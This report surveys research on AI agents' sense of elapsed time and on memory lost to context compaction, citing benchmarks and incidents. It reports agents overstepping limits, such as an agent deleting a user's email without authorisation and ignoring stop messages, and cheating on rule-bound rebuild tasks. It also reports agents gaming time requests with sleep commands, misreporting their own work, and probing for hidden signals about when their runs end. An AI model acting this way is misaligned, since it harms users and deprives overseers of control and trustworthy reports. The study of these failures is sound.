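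None of these additions can show how many times in total the harness will process the same saved context, because it may process it again next week. An agent can at most assign probabilities to the possible totals, and it then faces the same difficulties as in any resumed or copied session.

An identifier distinguishes copies only if the harness creates it after copying the context. A session identifier already in the saved text will be the same in every copy. But an identifier created before the copying is more useful for preventing repeated actions. Suppose the agent has decided to send a payment, and the context already contains a payment number when the harness copies the session. Both copies will use that number, so a bank that accepts each number only once will make a single payment. If each copy instead made up its own number, the bank would make two payments.

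## Experiments on whether models track elapsed time

A model can't reliably say more about the time than its context implies, so experimenters have to control the time information in the context to find out how much of it the model uses. Researchers have tested three abilities: predicting how long a task will take, recalling how long it took, and acting on the time that has passed or remains. An agent can have one of these without the others. Unlike the other two, prediction remains uncertain even for an agent with a clock and a complete record, because runs that are identical so far can still differ in length.

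### Negotiating against a deadline

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on several issues, such as salary and start date, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. In the control condition, the agents were told the time limit at the start and nothing more about time. In the other condition, every message came with the number of seconds left.

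With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT, the agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 control negotiations (4 percent) and in 97 of 300 with the countdown (32 percent). The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents with the countdown accepted them far more often. When the limit was set at five to nine messages instead of in seconds, agents using the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 percent of negotiations. Control negotiations averaged 6.7 messages, so the agents usually had time to send enough messages to reach a deal.

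The control agents had no wall clock, but they could work out a minimum for the elapsed time by counting the words in the transcript. This gave them more information than a step clock, which shows only how many messages have gone by. The experiment simulated speech, so the software deducted time for speaking each message at 150 words a minute, in addition to the time the model took to generate it. The system prompts explained the speaking rule to both agents. After 500 words, for example, an agent could tell that at least 200 seconds had passed. The average control negotiation contained 627 words, or 251 seconds of speech, and the average limit was 300 seconds. Agents could therefore infer most of the elapsed time from the text, but not the generation time.

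In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues ran follow-up conditions on three models, with a new control group and a new countdown group each time. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Batch | What the agents received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | limit stated once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| A | limit repeated at every turn | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
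| A | countdown | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| B | limit stated once | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| B | instruction to estimate the time left before acting | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| B | countdown | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

Repeating the time limit adds no information about the time, but it helped two of the models a little. Telling the models to estimate the time left adds no information either, yet with GPT-5.1-chat-latest it led to more deals than the countdown did. That model evidently had enough information to do much better than 4 percent but did not use it unprompted. With GPT-5-mini, the same instruction made results worse, even when the researchers removed the speaking rule.

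An improvement after such an instruction does not prove that the model estimated the time well. In another follow-up, every message reminded the agent that the deadline was approaching and told it to act with urgency. The reminder was the same at every turn, so it did not indicate how much time was left, yet GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with it than with the countdown. The model therefore scored low in the control condition partly because it did not consider the deadline when deciding on an offer.

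The countdown raised the share of deals in nine of ten model configurations, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, so its results are little evidence of whether it tracks time. GPT-5 averaged only about 2.5 messages per negotiation because it spent so long reasoning. The researchers did not test people under the same conditions, so nobody knows how well a human pair would do without a countdown.

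### Length as a substitute for time

The length of a context may be a clue to elapsed time even if the context contains no times. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer reply must have taken longer. The models were right in 67 to 92 percent of cases from the text alone, and 93 to 100 percent when the prompt included the number of tokens.

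The researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time, so the correct answer depended only on the timestamps. Two models trained to reason at length were right at least 98 percent of the time. Two large models without this training scored 74 and 83 percent, and two small ones 48 and 27 percent. When the prompt also gave the token counts, which were correct but irrelevant, the large models fell to 40 and 49 percent and the small ones to 16 and 13 percent. The two reasoning models lost less than four points. The added text made all six models less accurate, although extra text can't reduce what an agent knows in the sense of K.

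The models in this test judged other models' replies, but in a separate game they had to manage their own time. Each model moved through a grid to find a bomb, and the game's clock advanced with every token of reasoning, for example by five seconds for every 500 tokens. The prompt showed the time left at each step. Two of the four models tested wrote less and less as time ran out, while another was brief throughout and hardly changed. Because the models could read the time left, the game tested whether they acted on that information and didn't show whether they could track time without it.

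Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary, and then measured how long they took. Most tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically guessed too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual durations. Garikaparthi's summary figure of four to seven times too long therefore describes only GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

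The prompts contained no times and no information about the model's speed. Garikaparthi points out that 200 tokens of code might take 4, 8 or 20 seconds, depending on the hardware and the connection. The text is the same in all three cases, so the model can't know the duration. But this doesn't explain why estimates would be six times too long on average. A model that had learned its usual speed could be right on average without knowing how long any particular reply took. The two OpenAI models seem to have used a poor prior, perhaps one based on how long people take.

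Models scored close to chance when comparing the durations of two tasks, which should be easier than estimating a duration in seconds. Garikaparthi chose 26 pairs on which simple rules of thumb would fail, and all four models scored between 46 and 58 percent. In 11 of the pairs, the task that sounded harder was faster. For instance, a model wrote a program labelled "hard" in 9.4 seconds but took 10.1 seconds over a "medium" logic puzzle. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of these 11 pairs, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty.

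The evidence for this is weak. A model that guesses would score 2 or lower about 3 percent of the time, but Garikaparthi tested four models. If all four guessed independently, the chance that at least one would score that low is about 12 percent. The other three scored 45 to 55 percent on these pairs.

Asking the models after the task how long it had taken did not help much. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds on average when the actual time was 8 seconds, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds when it was 19. In six longer tasks with tools, some estimates were too low, with GPT-4o estimating 30 seconds for runs that took ten minutes.

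### Timestamps that models do not use

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an agent reuses an earlier tool result or calls the tool again when a user later asks a question that the result would answer. Elapsed time matters for a share price, which may be out of date within a minute, but not for the radius of the Earth, which will not change.

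Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 such conversations, each in three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last question. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions (54 percent) in which the judges clearly favoured one option. A model's *normalized alignment rate* is the average of how often it calls the tool when people want it to and how often it refrains when they don't. A model scores 50 percent if it always calls the tool or never calls it.

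Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55 percent. A higher score was unlikely, because the three versions of a conversation differ only in their timestamps.

The researchers then put a timestamp on every message, so models could work out the elapsed time by subtraction, yet no model scored above 65 percent. Stating the length of the gap helped little, so subtraction was not the main obstacle. An agent also has to judge how quickly prices or bookings change, and when people would want a fresh check. Because the score measures agreement with those preferences, a model could know that exactly 20 minutes had passed, consider the old result good enough and still lose marks. The scores with timestamps therefore reflect how models use and weigh the elapsed time, rather than the lack of information that affects scores without timestamps.

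Several results suggest that the models often ignored the timestamps. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, even in cases where people preferred a direct answer. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if more turns meant more time had passed, although the timestamps gave the actual time. In the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models, fewer than 4 percent of the traces contained a timestamp, and between 9 and 16 percent contained any word about time.

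Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but most other models very little. Training on people's preferences produced large gains in the small open models tested. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may exceed 65 percent.

*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training can matter. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, multiple-choice questions about what to do next. For example, if a saved result is valid for an hour, the agent should reuse it after 30 minutes and refresh it after two hours. They fed the elapsed time as a number directly into the model's internal computations and trained small added components to use it. The prompt text did not state the elapsed time, so the agent's local state here includes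 this number as well as the context.

| Model and time information | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| original model, no time | 37% |
| original model, time in the text | 37% |
| trained on the internal number, correct number | 93% |
| trained on the internal number, number set to zero | 55% |
| trained on the internal number, number from another question | 33% |
| trained on times in the text, time in the text | 99% |

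The original model did no better when the text included the time, although the text then contained enough information to determine the right answer. After training on such text, it was almost always right. When the version with the internal number received a wrong number, it usually chose the action that would have suited the wrong time. Siavoshian and colleagues state that none of this is autonomous time tracking, since an outside clock supplies the number. The training also transferred poorly. The model scored 51 percent on questions about when a usage quota resets, a type it had met only in combination with others. A few lines of ordinary code answer every question correctly.

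### Taking the times out of a finished session

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) is the most direct test of recall. The benchmark uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and tests agents in their own harnesses, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

For the recall test, the researchers took each agent's finished runs of 23 tasks. Ten were difficult multiple-choice questions in science, ten required the agent to reproduce published research, and three were other jobs at a computer terminal. They then asked how many minutes the task had taken, under five conditions that left the agent with less and less:

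| Condition | What the agent had when it answered |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | a copy of the session, its usual tools and a tool showing the elapsed time |
| Native | a copy of the session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | a copy of the session, with all tools off |
| Replay | a transcript rebuilt from the log and sent to the model outside its harness, without tools |
| Scrubbed | a rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other explicit time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning |

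The design varies the local state while keeping the run the same. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko express errors as factors and take their geometric mean. For a 20-minute run, estimates of 10 minutes and 40 minutes are both wrong by a factor of 2.

With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. They differed little among the Native, Context-only and Replay conditions. Scrubbing changed them much more. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, while Astra's grew about 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold, both to a factor of about 2.6.

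An earlier post about the project, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, described a more gradual decline. Estimates became slightly worse without tools, clearly worse when the model received only a rebuilt transcript, and about twice as bad again after scrubbing. The later paper, which used newer models, confirms that scrubbing worsens estimates the most, but it does not confirm that each earlier step has much effect.

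Turning off the tools made little difference because the question was about a finished run. An agent without tools can't look at a clock, but it needed only the time between two past events, not the present time. Every transcript the researchers examined contained time cues, such as the duration of a tool call or timestamps in a log. If an early file listing shows 21:41 and a late one 22:05, the agent can infer that at least about 24 minutes passed between the two files' changes, if the clock was right. Many agents searched their own transcripts for such readings. The accurate estimates are therefore evidence that these models use written times well when asked about them directly, not that they have an internal clock.

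The scrubbed transcripts still show how many steps the agent took. In a preliminary study, the number of visible events in a transcript had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime for Claude Code, but only 0.52 for Codex. A linear prediction from the event count would therefore account for about 83 percent of the variation in runtime for Claude Code and 27 percent for Codex. Even if the correlation were perfect, an agent with a scrubbed transcript would have to guess the number of seconds per event, which a researcher who has measured the runtimes can calculate. The earlier post also found that the agents' estimates had a correlation of 0.4 with the true runtime after controlling for transcript length, so the agents were using more than length. One likely reason is that their sessions contained times.

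For Sol and Astra, most of the error after scrubbing came from the science questions. Without those runs, the typical factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. An agent answering a science question does little except reason, and the scrubbing removed the encrypted reasoning along with the times, so there was probably little left to count. Because the researchers removed both at once, the test cannot show how much each removal contributed to the error.

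In 29 of its 46 scrubbed answers, Astra gave a number only after the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Fable did this 8 times, and Sol never did. If the remaining text is compatible with many durations, declining to name one is the correct response under K, but a benchmark that scores only the final number gives no credit for it.

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* also analyses logs from AI Village, a project in which models from several companies have worked together on computers since April 2025. When timestamps were present, the agents reported their working times accurately. Across 6,070 pauses that agents chose to take, the gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled. This fits the theory, because an agent adds nothing to its context while it is idle. But the logs don't come from an experiment, and pauses may differ from working periods in other ways.

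The same logs show that estimates can spread between agents. After an agent read another agent's estimate, its own next estimate was within 2 minutes of that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Once, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it. The confirmation looks like independent evidence in the transcript, but the second agent may have relied only on the first agent's message.

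### Predicting minutes and predicting tokens

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the three agents to forecast how long each of the 222 tasks would take them, and measured the actual times in separate runs without a time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median runtimes were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Between 63 and 83 percent of forecasts were too high, and the typical error was a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

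These agents did distinguish long tasks from short ones. The researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of forecast and runtime. A slope of 1 means forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes, and a slope of 0 means they do not change with runtime. The slopes were 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra. In a preliminary study on rebuilding computer programs from scratch, the slopes for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were only 0.24 and 0.19. Both tended to predict about 90 minutes regardless of the program. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated on average because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were much too long.

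The size of the bias depends on the tasks and models. In the first post, Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of 3 and Sol by a factor of 7. In the final paper, which used a different selection of tasks, the average overestimate was a factor of about 3 for Sol and 1.3 for the newer Fable 5.1.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, seem to have found the opposite bias. They recorded complete runs by five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a given turn, told the model how much of its budget it had used, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimates were more often too low than too high.

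In the discussion of *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a reader objected that earlier papers had already reported similar overestimates, and the reply cited BAGEN as reaching opposite conclusions. But the two studies measured different things. In three of BAGEN's four settings the budget was in tokens, and none of the four required an estimate of the run's wall-clock duration. The warehouse budget includes time, but in simulated weeks. The timing of the question does not explain the difference, because in a pilot study Lin and colleagues asked for the total number of tokens at the start and still got underestimates.

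The same model could have both biases. Suppose it predicts that a task will take 1,000 tokens and two minutes, and the task takes 2,000 tokens and 40 seconds. The model predicted half the actual tokens but three times the actual time, because its prediction allowed 0.12 seconds per token when the true figure was 0.02. Asking the same models for both numbers on the same tasks would test this explanation.

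The BAGEN prompts stated how much the models had already spent but could not state how much they would spend later, so it is reasonable to ask for a range instead of a single figure. On the software repairs, between 6.5 and 44 percent of the ranges contained the true figure, depending on the model. Models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that would fail, they still judged the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

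### Working for as long as the user asks

The largest part of AgentTime tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each agent every task with three different durations, the longest usually 16 times the shortest. Across tasks, the durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock whenever they liked, but they had to choose to do so.

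Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, Sol in 39 percent and Fable in 4 percent. The next table compares the typical error on this test with the errors in prediction and recall:

| Typical error, as a factor | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| predicting a task's duration | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| recalling it without time cues | about 2.6 | 5.4 | about 2.6 |
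| working for a requested duration | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Fable was the best of the three at prediction and the worst at keeping to a requested time. An agent can keep to a requested time without knowing how long the task would naturally take, as long as it checks the clock often enough and is willing to continue or stop accordingly.

Fable's working time depended mostly on its own estimate of how long the task needed. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked 1.9 times longer, Sol 5 times and Astra 12 times. To test whether the harness caused this difference, the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Astra followed the requested times somewhat less closely in Claude Code, and Fable followed them somewhat more closely in Codex, but the gap between the two models remained large.

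Part of Fable's difficulty came from checking the clock too late. In the swapped harness, it received a chemistry question with the instruction to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock to pace itself, and it answered after 15 minutes. It had counted the 75 seconds from that first reading. Without a starting time, it could not tell from the reading that the 75 seconds were already up. Even with a starting time in the prompt, it would have had to check the clock earlier to finish on time.

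An agent can also meet a time request without doing useful work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had finished an agentic task on time. In 11 runs, it was still working near the end, either improving the result or waiting for a necessary job. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. All four on-time Fable runs they read met the standard for continued work. For all three agents, the score on nearly two thirds of the tasks was the same with the longest time request as with the shortest, and it improved on only about a quarter.

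These results come from one run for each task and duration, with a single wording of the request and each model at its highest reasoning setting. Runtimes also depend on the speed of the provider's servers. Repeating 20 of Astra's question runs through a different provider reduced the number that finished on time from 12 to 7, although the typical error rose only from a factor of 1.06 to 1.09.

Agents may also look for time information they weren't given. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation from September 2026 into agents that apparently came from internal OpenAI runs. The investigation reported that the agents used an external "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end.

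## Tests and reports of agents losing their own history

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the agent had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces part of the problem to a fault in the harness. The fault made the agent's memory depend on how long its user had been away, which the agent could not observe.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or called a tool. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, but delete it after a period of inactivity and must process the whole text again if the user returns. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a conversation of 900,000 tokens in which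 a single new message after such a break would use up a large part of the user's allowance. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this processing by having the harness clear older reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the harness keep clearing reasoning on every later turn, until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

Suppose an agent compares two software libraries, rejects the first in its reasoning because of the library's licence, and installs the second. The user then leaves. The context doesn't change while the user is away, but the harness tracks the time. If the user writes after 50 minutes, the harness sends the model the whole context. If the user writes after 70 minutes, it leaves out the older reasoning. The agent then still knows that it installed the second library but not why, so if the user asks for something faster, it may install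 the first.

Because of the bug, each later request kept only the most recent block of reasoning, so the agent also lost its reasons for what it did after the user came back. If the user sent a message while a tool call was running, the message counted as a new turn, and the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work.

Perfect recall would have failed even without the bug, because the intended clearing also removes reasoning. In principle, the missing reasoning also gives information about time. If the model always reasons before it acts, and reasoning goes missing only after an idle hour, then an agent without its older reasoning knows, in the sense of K, that the user was away for more than an hour. A model could work this out only if it had learned when reasoning is cleared.

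### Why the tests missed it

The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says the fault was missed because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and because a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. It adds that an internal experiment with message queues made the fault even harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

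A test could have caught the fault by moving the harness's clock forward an hour and then inspecting the context over several turns. One turn would not have been enough, because the first clearing was intentional.

Idle sessions are ordinary for some people, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

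The complaints do not show how much harm the fault did, because Anthropic also ran the model at a lower default reasoning effort from March 4 to April 7 and told it to write less from April 16 to 20. Anthropic does not say how many sessions crossed the one-hour limit. The case is still unusually good evidence because the company could read the code and see exactly what had left the context.

### Lost, unused or never recorded

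Without that kind of access, forgetful behaviour has at least three possible explanations, and only one of them is a failure of perfect recall:

| Explanation | How to check | Does perfect recall fail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information has left the local state. | Put it back and see whether the error goes away. | yes |
| It is present, but the model does not use it. | Read the context at the moment of the error. | no |
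| It was never in the local state. | Read the earlier contexts. | no |

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, ran the first of these checks on completed actions. They took 300 compressed histories of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each ending just before the model chose its next action. One version of each history included the latest tool call and its result, and the other omitted them. The model repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the history included the call and its result, and 48.8 percent when it didn't.

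The record therefore matters a great deal for the next step, but it is not enough to prevent repeated calls over a whole task. With its full history, Qwen3-8B still repeated a call and got the same result at least once in 29.0 percent of runs, compared with 57.3 percent when the harness summarized the history at 4,096 tokens. In 25.2 percent of the runs with summarized history, it repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context. Summaries that listed every past call hardly helped.

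Chen and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken it out of a loop. The share of runs with repeats fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent under the same compression threshold, so much of the repetition came from how the model used its context. The task success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 percent, which suggests the repeats wasted effort more often than they caused failure.

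Repeated calls don't always mean that an agent has lost the earlier result, either. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, 81 percent of the repeated calls by one group of models rechecked a value that was still in memory. The study's explanation is that a model that has low confidence in its result keeps checking it.

### The deleted inbox

The best-known report of a lost instruction comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. Yue asked OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts from February 2026 that Willison reproduced, Yue writes that this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting email. Yue could not stop it by phone and had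 to run to the computer hosting it.

If Yue is right about the cause, the instruction was no longer in the agent's local state. But that does not explain why the agent kept issuing commands in the screenshots while Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. A compaction that had already happened cannot have removed these messages. The screenshots don't show whether the harness kept them out of the agent's context while it was working, or whether they were in its context and the model did not act on them.

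Yue was also unsure about the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, when someone suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that all the ones Yue could find were already gone, but that one might have remained. The posts do not include the summary that replaced the conversation, which would show whether the instruction survived.

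The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the case based on one press article and cautiously describes an agent that "reportedly tried" to delete emails. A report like this can show that a failure happens but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent kept its instruction, and few people would publish a report of one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b nearly the same instruction and a large inbox, compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorize any deletion. They combined 20 random seeds with five such messages, for 100 sessions:

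| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
| --- | --- |
| before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| after compaction | 30 of 100 |
| after compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The first two rows differ in more than the compaction, since only the later stage included a message telling the agent to carry on, so a comparison within the later stage is more informative. There, the agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions (37 percent) where the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8 percent) where the summary had kept it. If each seed produced one summary, however, there were only 20 independent summaries, and the evidence is weaker than the session counts suggest.

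Losing the instruction therefore seems to explain most of the deletions, but not all. In the last row, the instruction was in the user's latest message, and the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. At least one summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam email, so the agent may have followed the summary instead of the user.

### Which instructions survive a summary

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 standing instructions into long conversations, coding sessions and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17 percent of the instructions survived compaction. That average includes two simple methods that kept almost none: retaining just the last five turns, and deleting words that a small model rates as unimportant. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest model they tested as a summarizer, kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the setting. The long conversations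 and coding sessions were assembled from shorter ones on similar topics, so an early instruction may have seemed to belong to a finished task. However, no method kept more than 28.6 percent of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects.

Keeping standing instructions in a separate list worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any standing instruction to a list, which the harness then attached to the summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. On two-option questions testing whether a model would comply, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54 percent to 93–96 percent.

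Stronger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

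Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a dropped rule tends to stay missing. But part of the rise may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. At the lowest compaction threshold, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, so the later summaries may come mostly from models that drop more rules.

The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start it. They suggest that cheating could even lead to the loss of the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

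The losses were smaller in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 Claude Code sessions. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, or 75.5 percent according to a second model acting as judge. It lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its own files, but an instruction like "Don't touch the database" may exist only in the conversation.

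### Reasons for earlier decisions

Salle and colleagues also removed the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote each summary. When the task was to reproduce published research, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. The test used three papers with two runs of each, so the difference between the models is uncertain.

Whether the loss matters seems to depend on whether the information also exists elsewhere. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed most of an agent's reasoning after each step but kept its actions and their results. Over 260 tasks, the average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. After individual removals, the agent reworked the lost plan or conclusion, reasoned at greater length or replanned in 67.3 percent of cases where the plan or conclusion existed only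 in the reasoning. The figure was 36.2 percent when the conclusion was also in code, a file or a tool's output. In a more controlled test, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but deleting reasoning after the agent had written the corresponding code did not.

This helps explain why the Claude Code fault was so noticeable. The code shows which library an agent installed, but usually not why it rejected another. Clearing the agent's reasoning on every turn removes this kind of information unless the agent has written it down elsewhere.

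### Summaries against the full record

A summary can also lose something that its writer never knew. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. A player who knows nothing fails, while one who reads a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always succeeds. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with chains of eight agents that played one round each:

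| What each new agent received | What the writer of the note could see | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the full record of earlier rounds | no note | as good as the single agent |
| a 300-character note | the full record of earlier rounds | recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss, in the games where it was largest |
| a 300-character note | the previous note and one round | lost 19 to 48 percent of what the single agent gained from its history |

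The first row shows that replacing the agent causes no loss if its successor gets the whole record. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. A rule may be inferable only from several rounds together, so if each writer sees only one round and a short note, the writers drop the evidence before any agent has understood it. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list changed little. All six models lost something, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, though each lost most in games at the limit of its ability.

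This suggests keeping the full transcript and writing each new summary from it. Just storing the transcript where the agent can read it is less effective. When Salle and colleagues saved the whole conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find the file, two models did about as well as with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

One reason may be that a fluent summary does not look incomplete, so an agent that mistakes it for the original has no reason to check it. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), agents using the model Kimi K2.7 repaired software with a very small context. With their full history, they reread files 10.9 times per task. Methods that left a visible gap added 3.8 to 5.0 rereadings, while a summary added only 2.35. Agents with summaries also opened fewer new files.

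In *Handoff Debt* (2026), one coding agent took over another's unfinished task. An agent that received only the code repeated tests that its predecessor had already run. Including the raw record of the predecessor's work made the first prompt large, but often saved tokens overall because the successor had less to rediscover.

### Memory files that agents do not open

Memory files avoid repeated summarizing, but only if the agent reads them. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a team had approved one of two equivalent login modules, and nothing in the code showed which. Two models each chose the wrong module in all five trials without a record from the earlier session, but always chose the right one when they had the record. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so both models probably preferred the module that the team happened not to have approved.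 The experiment shows that the record supplied missing information, but the error rate without it depends on which module the researchers designated as correct.

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested Claude Code both with notes the agent had to look up and with notes the harness inserted. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had a memory tool containing four notes relevant to its programming task but never used the tool in 114 turns. It still completed the task, so it may not have needed the notes.

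Saha's other test made lookup more necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten facts once, such as a deadline for undoing a release, in a file that Saha then deleted. The agent then examined other files through 108 forced compactions. All ten facts were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries, including the first. Towards the end, the agent searched the harness's session files on disk to reconstruct the facts. In a second version, the harness successfully reinserted all ten facts after every compaction, although the final summary contained none of them. The facts had little to do with the work in between, so it was reasonable to leave them out of the summaries.

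### Agents that misreport what they did

An agent that loses a record of its work can give a false account of the past as well as repeat the work. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that had just fixed a bug when the software managing its context removed the record of the edit but left older text describing the faulty code. When the agent reread the file, it found the fix, concluded that the issue had "already been fixed", and repeated this for the rest of the session. The bug had been fixed, but the agent no longer knew that it had made the fix itself.

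In another session described there, the software removed the task itself, which was to analyse a problem without changing any code. The agent said it had read the problem report, then invented a different problem and submitted an unrelated change. Both sessions show failures of perfect recall. In each, the agent could have recovered the information with its ordinary tools, but nothing in its context indicated that anything was missing.

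An agent can also misreport its actions without forgetting anything. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied requests, such as charging a customer, that time out. The agent knows it sent the request but not whether the service carried it out. Li ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When the service had already acted and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes. When the service acted 90 seconds after the request, an early check found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56 percent of episodes.

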